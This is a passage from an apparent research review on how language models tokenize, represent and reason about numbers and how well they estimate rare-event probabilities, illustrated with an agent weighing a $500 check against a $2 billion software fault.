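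Grouping digits from the left suits decimals because their place value is counted from the decimal point. The first group of three after the point always stands for thousandths. Hugging Face's right-to-left rule would split 0.0001 into 0|.|0|001, so "001" would stand for one thousandth in 0.001, one ten-thousandth in 0.0001 and one millionth in 0.000001. The rule can therefore make small probabilities harder to read, even though it helps with billions.

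Commas don't always produce three-digit groups either. Reddy and colleagues show that GPT-4o splits 922,436.38 at the comma and the decimal point. In the Indian format, the same number is written 9,22,436.38, which GPT-4o splits into groups of one, two and three digits.

*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (Chetverina, 2026) proposes labelling every group of three digits with its size, so 12345678 would be written roughly as "12 million 345 thousand 678". Groups after a decimal point would have their own labels, and the full set would cover sizes from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. The model would no longer have to count groups to work out the size of the first one. Chetverina leaves testing the idea to later studies.

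### Giving the model the value itself

A more radical approach replaces the pieces with one token that carries the number's value. A model represents every token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The model learns ordinary embeddings from text, but a program can calculate a number's embedding directly.

Zhou et al. (2026), in *FoNE*, do this with Fourier features, which work like a set of dials. One dial turns once every 10 units, the next once every 100, the next once every 1,000, and so on. For 12345678, the first dial stands at 0.8 of a turn, the second at 0.78 and the third at 0.678. Each dial contributes two entries to the embedding,

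cos(2πx / T) and sin(2πx / T),

where x is the number and T is the dial's period. To add two numbers, the model only has to add the angles on each dial, and the carries take care of themselves. The idea came from ordinary models, which develop similar repeating patterns for number tokens without being told to, according to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024).

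A 38-million-parameter model using these embeddings beat a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters at addition, subtraction and multiplication. It answered more than 100,000 test questions without an error. To reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, it needed 64 times less training data than models with ordinary tokens.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, use the format in which computers store decimals. It writes a number as a sign, a significand (a value from 1 up to 2) and a power of two, using 64 bits in all. Each bit becomes one entry in the embedding. Here is the company software example in this format:

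- One in a million is 1.048576 × 2⁻²⁰.
- $2 billion is about 1.8626 × 2³⁰.
- Their product is about 1.9531 × 2¹⁰, or $2,000.

To multiply, the model multiplies the significands and adds the exponents, here −20 + 30 = 10. The exponent gives the number's order of magnitude, so the model doesn't have to count zeros. The format covers values from about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸.

In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, small models using this encoding compared, added, multiplied and divided almost perfectly. Models using Fourier embeddings learned to add but struggled with multiplication and division. These results seem to contradict Zhou et al., which may be because Kreitner and colleagues' test was probably harder. They trained each model on several tasks at once, with numbers spanning 29 powers of ten. They also show that multiplication is difficult with dials because the model has to recover the digits,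 multiply them and set the dials again.

The bit encoding has weaknesses too. It did worse than ordinary tokens at calculating averages, perhaps because writing a number as several tokens lets a model work on it step by step. Training also penalizes every wrong bit equally, even though a wrong bit in the exponent can change the value by many powers of ten and a wrong final bit changes it by less than one part in a quadrillion.

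No large model is publicly known to use either method. Kreitner and colleagues tested only small models, and they leave open how a commercial system would recognize numbers in text and write them back in the right format. A parser could easily give 0.000001 and 1e-6 the same embedding, but "one in a million" would need extra rules.

### How much does tokenization still matter?

Regrouping the same digits nearly doubled Llama 3.1's accuracy on ten-digit sums, so tokenization caused many of that model's errors. It explains much less of stronger models' errors. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models were excellent at addition even with little or no reasoning, although several still split numbers into pieces. An amount in the trillions has only 13 digits, so most budget sums fall within that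 range.

Multiplication was much harder. Without reasoning, no model averaged more than about nine correct leading digits out of 15. Reasoning improved the results, but a single calculation took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. Kreitner and colleagues attribute part of that token use to tokenization. However, an expected-value calculation rarely needs 15 digits. For example, multiplying one in a million by $2 billion only requires calculating 1 × 2 and getting the number of zeros right.

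Tokenization is therefore probably a minor cause of bad decisions by current frontier models, at least when they can work through the steps. It remains a plausible cause of errors in small models and in systems that have to answer immediately. Running code prevents most of the remaining errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro made few mistakes on the long additions when it could use Python, and those came from sums where it didn't run the code or miscopied its output.

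## Do models represent how big a number is?

A tokenizer may split 2,000,000,000 into several pieces, which the model has to treat as one amount, a thousand times larger than 2,000,000. The model's answers don't always show whether it does this, because it may reach a right answer by matching digits, or register the size correctly but fail to use it and answer wrongly. Researchers therefore look at the activity inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

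### How a linear probe works

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a new list of numbers, called a hidden state. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 entries. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to recover some quantity from such a list. For the size of a number x, it has the form

log₂(x) ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the entries of the hidden state. Researchers give the model thousands of questions containing known numbers and record the hidden state at the end of each number. They choose the weights w and the constant b to fit most of these examples, then test the formula on the rest. Predicting the logarithm makes errors proportional. If the formula is off by 1, it is off by a factor of two, whether the number is 50 or 5 billion.

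A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few examples perfectly even if it has found nothing of interest. This happened in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), where a probe fitted to 26 numbers had a perfect score at every layer. Testing on new numbers guards against this. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) also fitted probes to random numbers that never appeared in the questions, and those probes did much worse than the ones fitted to the numbers in the questions.

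Even a successful probe only shows that the information is present in a simple form. The model may not use it.

### Right inside, wrong in the answer

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner probed seven open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 11,200 questions, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, using numbers with two to nine digits. A probe on Mistral-7B recovered the size of these numbers with a median error of about 2.3%, compared with about 19% for numbers from scientific papers.

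An error of 19% is less than 0.08 of a power of ten. In the company software example, an agent that misread the $2 billion loss by 19% would put the expected loss between about $1,680 and $2,380, and would still pay $500 for the check. But 19% was the median error, and some errors must have been much larger, because the probe explained only 51% of the variation in the log size of numbers in the scientific papers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in real papers play many different roles, which a model may represent in different ways.

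The probes' accuracy also depended on which notation they were fitted to. A probe fitted to both ordinary decimals and scientific notation worked almost perfectly on both. One fitted only to decimals explained 56% of the variation when tested on scientific notation, and one fitted only to scientific notation explained 34% when tested on decimals. The single-notation probes therefore relied partly on features specific to how the number was written.

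A different kind of probe predicted which of the two numbers was larger. It was right more than 93% of the time in every model, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered correctly 94% of the time, as mentioned earlier, but nobody outside OpenAI can probe it. The table shows the accuracy of the probes and of the models' answers, before and after two kinds of further training.

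| Model | Probe | Answers before training | After ordinary training | After training with the probe's error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
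| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The gap before training is partly a product of the prompt. Each question followed one solved example in which the second number was larger. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always gave the second number, whatever the values. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 switched to always giving the first. All the models did better with more examples.

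The comparison also favored the probes, which learned from 8,000 solved questions while the models were given only one. Training the models on the same 8,000 questions raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, about five points below the probes' average. Most of the original gap therefore arose because the models had the relevant information but hadn't learned to use it to answer this kind of question.

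Yuchi and colleagues then tried to improve the internal comparison directly. Training adjusts a model to reduce a measure of error called the loss. They added a second term:

total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

The probe sat 90% of the way through the model's layers and predicted which number was larger. Training had to make the hidden states there more informative to reduce the probe's loss. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, which is 3.2 points higher than after ordinary training and means 38% fewer errors. (The abstract describes the 3.2 points as a gain over the base models, but the gain over those was more than 37 points.) Six of the seven models improved, and Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. Adding a loss for the size of each number, rather than for the comparison, didn't help.

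This result suggests, but doesn't prove, that better internal comparisons lead to better answers. The probe's loss uses the same correct answers as the ordinary training, so adding it may have just pushed the models harder toward those answers. Yuchi and colleagues also didn't change the hidden states while a model was answering, so they couldn't show that the model relies on the information their probes found.

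Their test leaves out the very small numbers that matter most for rare events. Every exponent in the synthetic questions was positive. The scientific papers could contain negative exponents, but the results don't report them separately. We therefore don't know whether these models represent one in a million as a tenth of one in 100,000. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It reports that numbers can be reconstructed accurately from major providers' embeddings, but that performance gets worse with more decimal places. The synthetic pairs were also grouped by number of digits, so most pairs probably differed by less than a factor of ten. The results may therefore not apply to comparisons such as a million with a billion.

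For decisions, the gap between what a model represents and what it answers matters more than noise in the representation. A 19% error can reverse a choice only when the options are nearly equal, but a model that always picks the second option will be wrong about half the time, however far apart the options are.

### A compressed number line

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested whether a logarithmic or an ordinary number line better describes the hidden states of six small models. On a logarithmic line, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, while on an ordinary one the distance from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the distance from 10 to 100. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, and looked at where numbers near each power of ten fell along it. Unlike fitting a probe, this method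 doesn't use the value of each number to find the direction.

An index of the spacing measures how much each gap between powers of ten grows compared with the one before. The index is 10 for an ordinary number line and 1 for a logarithmic one. The six models scored between 0.54 and 1.33, so their spacing was close to logarithmic or even more compressed.

Two results weaken this evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were barely in order along the line, with a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect order. The other five models scored at least 0.93. Larger numbers also tend to have more tokens, so a model might only represent length. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked this with random letter strings of matching lengths. The strings were in almost no order in GPT-2 Large, but in Pythia, an open research model, they had a rank correlation of 0.89 and an index of 0.53, almost the same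 as the 0.94 and 0.54 for numbers.

Cacioli separated size from length more directly, using methods from the study of human perception. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the starting amount. Someone who can only just tell 10 dots from 12 will need about 120 dots to notice a difference from 100. The Weber fraction is the ratio of the smallest noticeable difference to the starting amount, here 0.2. A logarithmic number line would produce this pattern, because equal ratios are equal distances on it.

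Cacioli measured the distances between the hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Llama's best layers, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while ordinary differences explained only 14% to 32%. In an analysis that included both log size and number of digits, log size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation and number of digits for 8% to 15%. The number of digits therefore contributes to the pattern, but much less than size, at least up to 1,000.

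Models may represent numbers on a logarithmic scale because small numbers are much more common in text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of an integer n fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.77. A logarithmic scale leaves more space between these common small numbers than between large ones. Cacioli notes that this evidence is only correlational, since nobody trained models on text with a different mix of numbers.

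The models' answers followed Weber's law less consistently than their hidden states did. When asked which of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger, Llama was right 75% of the time when they differed by 5% and 89% of the time when one was three times the other. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the two numbers than on their ratio.

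Both models also spaced durations and distances logarithmically but did no better than chance at comparing them. The questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days. The models' hidden states were more alike for different amounts in the same unit than for equal amounts in different units. Logarithmic spacing within one unit is of little use if the model can't relate that unit to another. Models could have the same problem with amounts in millions and billions, though Cacioli didn't test those.

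### Is the code linear or logarithmic?

Zhu and colleagues' result fits a logarithmic code, although their paper's title seems to contradict this. All their probes predicted log₂(x), so "linear" in the title describes the formula used to read the number, not the spacing of the numbers. Cacioli reconciles the two findings by pointing out, correctly, that a smooth logarithmic curve looks almost straight over a short stretch, so a linear probe can succeed on it, but there was less to reconcile than the title suggests.

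Zhu and colleagues used numbers of two to ten digits, which reach into the billions. The predictions correlated closely with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions fell into bands by digit count, and by layer 10 they were close to the true values. This suggests that the model first represents a number's rough order of magnitude based on its length, then refines it.

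There is some evidence that models use this information. When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's hidden states toward larger numbers, its answer to an addition problem increased in up to 73% of cases. In one case, the sum of 2,936 and 3,519 changed from 6,455 to 12,515. The effect depends on the layer. When Cacioli pushed Llama's hidden states toward larger numbers at an early layer, its choices shifted by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a push in a random direction. At a late layer, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the push had barely more effect than a random one. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) similarly reports that its interventions flipped models' comparisons only in about the first half of the layers. The layers with the clearest logarithmic spacing may therefore have little effect on a model's choices.

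### Digits and dials

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) argue that models represent a number's digits rather than its overall size. A model that calculated with approximate sizes should make errors close to the right answer, but when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831.

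Llama was also tested on comparing numbers that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it had compared overall sizes, a difference in the hundreds should have been the easiest to detect.

Levy and Geva then fitted probes that place each digit on a circle of ten positions, so that 9 is next to 0. These recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. A probe that placed the whole value on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. Turning the hundreds digit halfway round its circle, which should change 375 to 875, gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases and came close in 47%. The digit code therefore affects the output, but the models probably use other codes for numbers too.

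Periodic (Fourier) features, like the dials in *FoNE*, generalize the same idea. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) fitted probes built from periodic functions to six models from three families. In most layers, the probes identified numbers from 0 to 999 in ordinary text with more than 90% accuracy. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that OLMo 2 32B deviated from this pattern.

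Longer numbers were harder to recover. Štefánik and colleagues tried to read all the pieces of a number from the hidden state of its last token, using numbers between 10³ and 10¹⁸. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, they recovered the piece just before the last one 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of a billion or more, and was close to zero for the fifth piece back. No single hidden state seems to hold all the digits of a very large number, though the model can still get them from the earlier tokens through attention.

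To test whether the waves matter for arithmetic, the researchers nudged the model's activity toward the pattern for the right answer whenever it was about to give a wrong one. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The method isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

A periodic pattern on its own is weak evidence that a model understands numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every system it examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. When trained on the same text, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer (the type behind today's chatbots). Yet a probe could read a number's last digit only from the transformer, because other variation in the LSTM obscured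 the pattern.

The logarithmic and digit accounts can both be right. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral the sum 5,678 + 1,234 and replaced the activity at the digit 7 with activity from the same place in 9,999. The answer changed from 6,912 to 6,932, as if only that digit had become a 9. The model was adding digits, though a probe could also read the number's overall size. The two kinds of information complement each other, because a logarithmic reading with an error of a few percent can distinguish 678 from 12,345,678, which has the same last three digits, but is too coarse to distinguish 678 from 679.

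### Does a logarithmic code help or harm decisions?

A logarithmic code suits expected-value calculations because it turns multiplying a probability by an amount into addition. If a hidden state contained both logarithms, the model could get the answer with one weighted sum. Noise would have little effect on the decision. In the software example, even if the model overestimated or underestimated both figures by 19%, the expected loss would be between about $1,400 and $2,800, well above the $500 cost of the check. The relative precision would also be the same for billions as for thousands.

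Models don't necessarily take advantage of this. Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m requires the same kind of sum, shown here in base-10 logarithms:

log(110) − log(1.2) + log(0.01) − log(1) ≈ −0.04

The result is negative, so 1.2 m is longer. As described earlier, Sasaki and colleagues found that models rely heavily on crude cues about which numeral and which unit is larger. When they altered the activity of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing the parts that tracked the differences between the numerals and between the units steered its answers more reliably than changing the parts that tracked each length on a common scale. A model might similarly weigh a "tiny chance" against a "huge loss" without adding the logarithms accurately, but their experiments didn't involve probabilities.

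A logarithmic code makes differences between large numbers hard to detect. Suppose one supplier charges $2 billion and another charges $2.01 billion but includes a service worth $8 million. The second offer is $2 million worse. The prices differ by 0.5%, or about 0.002 of a power of ten, which is much less than the best probe's median error of 2.3%. An agent that judged by log size alone would therefore treat the prices as equal and choose the second offer to get the service.

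Probabilities close to 1 cause a similar problem. Success rates of 99.9% and 99.99% differ by only 0.0004 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, but the second means a tenth as many failures. An agent that compared the failure rates, 0.1% and 0.01%, would see a difference of 1 on the same scale. A decision with several possible outcomes also requires adding amounts, and logarithms don't make addition easier.

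These problems should mainly affect models that judge by rough size without calculating. A model that subtracts the two prices digit by digit will find the $10 million difference, and current frontier models are good at that kind of arithmetic.

A logarithmic code also doesn't determine how much weight a model gives an amount. A slide rule spaces its numbers logarithmically and still multiplies them correctly. On a logarithmic scale, $2 billion is only about 1.5 times as far from $1 as $2 million is, but a model that stores the amounts this way can still treat a $2 billion loss as a thousand times worse than a $2 million loss. The code alone therefore wouldn't explain why a model's choices respond too weakly to larger gains and losses.

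## How accurate are models' estimates of rare events and unknown quantities?

An agent that reads $2 billion correctly still has only half of what it needs to calculate an expected value. Contracts and accounts usually state amounts, but few documents state the chance that a software change will go wrong, so the agent has to estimate it. Sometimes it has to estimate the loss too. A bad estimate can reverse a decision just as a misread number can, and it is harder to catch because a reviewer has no original figure to compare it with. (How much weight a model gives to a probability that someone has already stated is a separate matter.)

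### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

A language model can produce a probability in two ways. It can state one in its answer, such as "about 5%". It also calculates a probability for every possible next token, and normally picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A model continuing a story about a fair coin flip should therefore write "heads" about half the time.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, used about 200,000 unfinished sentences to test whether models' probabilities match the numbers in a prompt. In one, someone draws blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. "Red" should have a probability of about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The prompts told the models to match the numbers, so GPT-4o should not have simply favored the likelier color. GPT-4o mini often chose the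 color mentioned first, and Llama 3.1 8B often chose the one mentioned second, regardless of how many marbles of each color there were.

These models are now old, and the test didn't cover rare events. Marbles of one color outnumbered those of the other by at most ten to one, so the less likely color always had a chance of at least 9%.

Models do much better when they have to state the probability. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave models the same information as a multiple-choice question and as a text to continue. One case concerns Sam, a hospital worker. Among the 18% of staff who work in surgical wards, 8% have burnout and 13% have anxiety. Among the rest, the figures are 16% and 10%. The chance that Sam has anxiety is

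0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% ≈ 11%.

Llama 3.3 70B chose this answer from a list with a probability of 99.96%. In an open conversation, it first named anxiety as the most likely condition because of the 13% rate in surgical wards. It then calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, which contradicted its first answer. An agent that writes its recommendation before its calculation could make the same mistake when diagnosing a software fault.

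Token probabilities are an even worse guide to events that almost never happen. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences about unlikely events with sentences about impossible ones. Under some conditions, every model in the study did worse than chance at giving the unlikely event the higher probability. For example, the models assigned a higher probability to a car being "given a parking ticket by the brake" than "by the explorer". Token probabilities depend on which words tend to appear together, and "brake" often appears near "car".

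A stated estimate is also limited by the model's knowledge of how often such things happen. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues compared answers from models including GPT-4o and several smaller ones with official US population statistics on subjects such as jobs, diabetes and heroin use. The best model fell 83 points short of the optimal score. An agent with web access could look up many of these figures, but there may be no figure to find for the failure rate of one company's software.

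### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

Models often describe a risk in words instead of numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into whole numbers from 0 to 100. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people give them. A person who reads that a fault is "unlikely" may therefore assume a smaller risk than the model meant.

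The researchers also ran a round-trip test. They gave a model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. The error is the distance between the two numbers. If a model turns 20 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 25, the error is 5.

| Model | Average round-trip error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
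| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Always answering 50 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than a program that always answers 50. The leading models were fairly consistent, but an average error of 4.5 points means very different things at different places on the scale. It hardly matters for a probability of 50%. If the same error turned 0.1% into 4.6%, the risk would look 46 times too large. (Errors may well be smaller near the ends of the scale, but the averages don't show this.)

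A scale of whole numbers can't represent rare events. One in a thousand and one in a million both round to 0, which the instructions defined as definitely not happening. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) offered nine models the phrase "exceptionally unlikely" for very small risks, but the lowest probability tested was 5%. Most models used the same phrase whenever they saw the same figures, but they didn't reliably use phrases expressing greater likelihood for higher probabilities.

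Even when a phrase is used consistently, it can cover very different probabilities. If "exceptionally unlikely" means anything below one in a thousand, the expected loss from a $2 billion fault could be anywhere from practically nothing to almost $2 million.

People's probability estimates can depend heavily on the answer format. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about one in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower. A model trained on human writing might show a similar effect, which would be easy to test by asking it for the same risk in both formats.

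### Forecasts below 1%

Models now forecast ordinary events well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that AI systems probably forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. But when *AI forecasting in 2026* came out, a team of professionals had still beaten the best bots in every comparison on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. We can't learn much from either result about how well models estimate tiny probabilities, because a forecaster can do well overall without distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million.

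Several studies have looked at whether models hedge, meaning that they keep their forecasts too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that pushing its system's forecasts toward 0% or 100% made them more accurate, which suggests that the originals were too cautious. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a correction of the same kind,

logit(new forecast) = √3 × logit(old forecast),

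where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and its forecasts got 1.7% worse. Cassi, a company with one of the better forecasting systems, makes no such correction because it finds current models broadly well calibrated, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

The formula changes a forecast of 40% to 33%, one of 10% to 2.2%, and one of 1% to about 0.035%, or one in 2,900. A correction that makes modest changes to ordinary forecasts can therefore make a rare event look 29 times less likely, and the usual accuracy scores would barely change.

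Other studies find the opposite problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All five were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and nearly 40 for GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting.

The results for unlikely events are better, but coarse. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it gave an event a chance of less than 10% or more than 90%. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), GPT-4.1's forecasts of up to about 70% matched how often the events happened. But a group that runs from 0% to 10% includes both a 9% risk and a one-in-a-million risk. A model that always said 1% for events that happened 0.01% of the time would look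 well calibrated in such a group, even though it exaggerated the risk a hundredfold.

At least one model answered exactly 0, instead of a very small probability, for some events that were unlikely but possible. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained this model by rewarding it for accurate forecasts. On another question, whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model called the chance "astronomically low" and concluded that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero". About 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1.

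A forecast of exactly zero is especially harmful in an expected-value calculation, because zero times any loss is zero. An agent that made this forecast would skip a $500 check for a fault that could cost $2 trillion.

Models also favor round numbers when they rate their confidence in their own answers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that three values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100, which implies no chance of error, in 68% of cases, but 21% of those answers were wrong. If models choose forecasts the same way, they may often choose 1% just because it is the smallest convenient number.

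We don't yet know whether models typically round tiny risks up to 1%, round them down to zero, or treat one in a thousand and one in a million alike. The examples suggest that their behavior depends on the training and the answer format. Testing this well is hard because it requires an enormous number of events.

### Why rare events are so hard to score

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it never happens in n trials, the 95% upper bound on p is the value for which this chance is 5%:

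(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n, where the 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. After 300 trials without an event, the probability could still be as high as 1%. Showing that a risk is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without an event, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A prediction-market test with 300 questions couldn't establish a risk below 1% even if every question were about the same kind of rare event.

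The most common score for forecasts makes matters worse. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right is unavoidable, so a wrong forecast adds only (f − p)². If the true probability is 0.0001 and the forecast is 0.000001, the error adds (0.000099)², or about 0.00000001. For a $2 billion fault, the same error lowers the estimated expected loss from $200,000 to $2,000.

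The logarithmic score penalizes this mistake much more. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. The table compares the two scores when the true probability is one in 10,000.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected loss from a $2 billion fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 0.0000999900 | 0.00102 | $200,000 |
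| 1 in a million | 0.0000999998 | 0.00138 | $2,000 |

The wrong forecast raises the Brier score by about 0.01% and the logarithmic score by about 35%. Averaging Brier scores over many questions would hide the difference. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with much more common events, in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rarer events perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rarer events but reduces the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.1, and so appears better.

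Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranks models with a score based on logarithmic scores, which should be more sensitive to rare events. But the logarithmic score still requires a large sample. If 1,000 independent questions each have a true probability of one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the events happens, and then a forecaster who always says one in a million scores better than one who gives the correct probability. The first forecaster does worse only on a question where the event happens, with a penalty of 13.8 compared with 9.2 for the correct probability.

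If a model forecasts zero and the event happens, the logarithmic score is infinite, so evaluators often raise any probability below some floor to that floor. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, analyzes a floor of 0.001. Suppose the true chance is one in 10,000. If the event happens, a forecast of zero and a correct forecast get the same penalty, because both are below the floor. If it doesn't happen, the forecast of zero gets the better score. Training a model on this score would therefore teach it to answer zero.

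A score is proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but adding a floor makes the logarithmic score improper for very rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares scores for cases in which researchers already know the true probability. Parulekar and Liu want a score that gives a tenfold error the same penalty at any scale, can handle an estimate of zero, and can penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

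Squared error fails the first of these tests, as the table shows. Squaring the exponent error solves that problem, but the resulting score isn't proper and has no value when the estimate is zero. The Itakura–Saito loss is proper and treats all scales alike. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss gives a penalty of about 94 to an estimate that is a hundred times too low and about 3.6 to one that is a hundred times too high. This suits the software company, which loses $500 on an unnecessary check but up to $2 billion if it skips a necessary one. The penalty becomes infinite at zero, so Parulekar and Liu add a small constant that keeps it large but finite.

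These scores can be used for lotteries, simulated machines and other cases with known probabilities. Testing models on such cases would avoid the need for three million real events, but it wouldn't show how well they estimate the chance of a fault in unfamiliar software.

### Estimating amounts to the nearest power of ten

Unknown quantities are easier to study than rare events because most questions about them have a definite answer. A Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, asks for a rough estimate of something few people know, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. A good estimate divides the area of the state by the area of a penny, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁴, or 400 trillion.

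FermiEval is a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The answers are whole powers of ten, and models give only the exponent, so "13" means 10^13. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. They asked small commercial models for a range that should contain the true answer with a given probability. The 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

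Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer under two methods. In the second, the researchers built the range from the model's token probabilities for each whole number.

| Intended certainty | Range stated by the model | Range built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

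The intended chance of a miss falls from one in ten in the first row to one in a hundred in the last, but the models' ranges miss about as often. Epstein and colleagues infer that models have trouble distinguishing rare events of different magnitudes. This is the closest thing to evidence that a model might treat one in a thousand and one in a million alike, but it is indirect because the models gave ranges of amounts, not probabilities of events.

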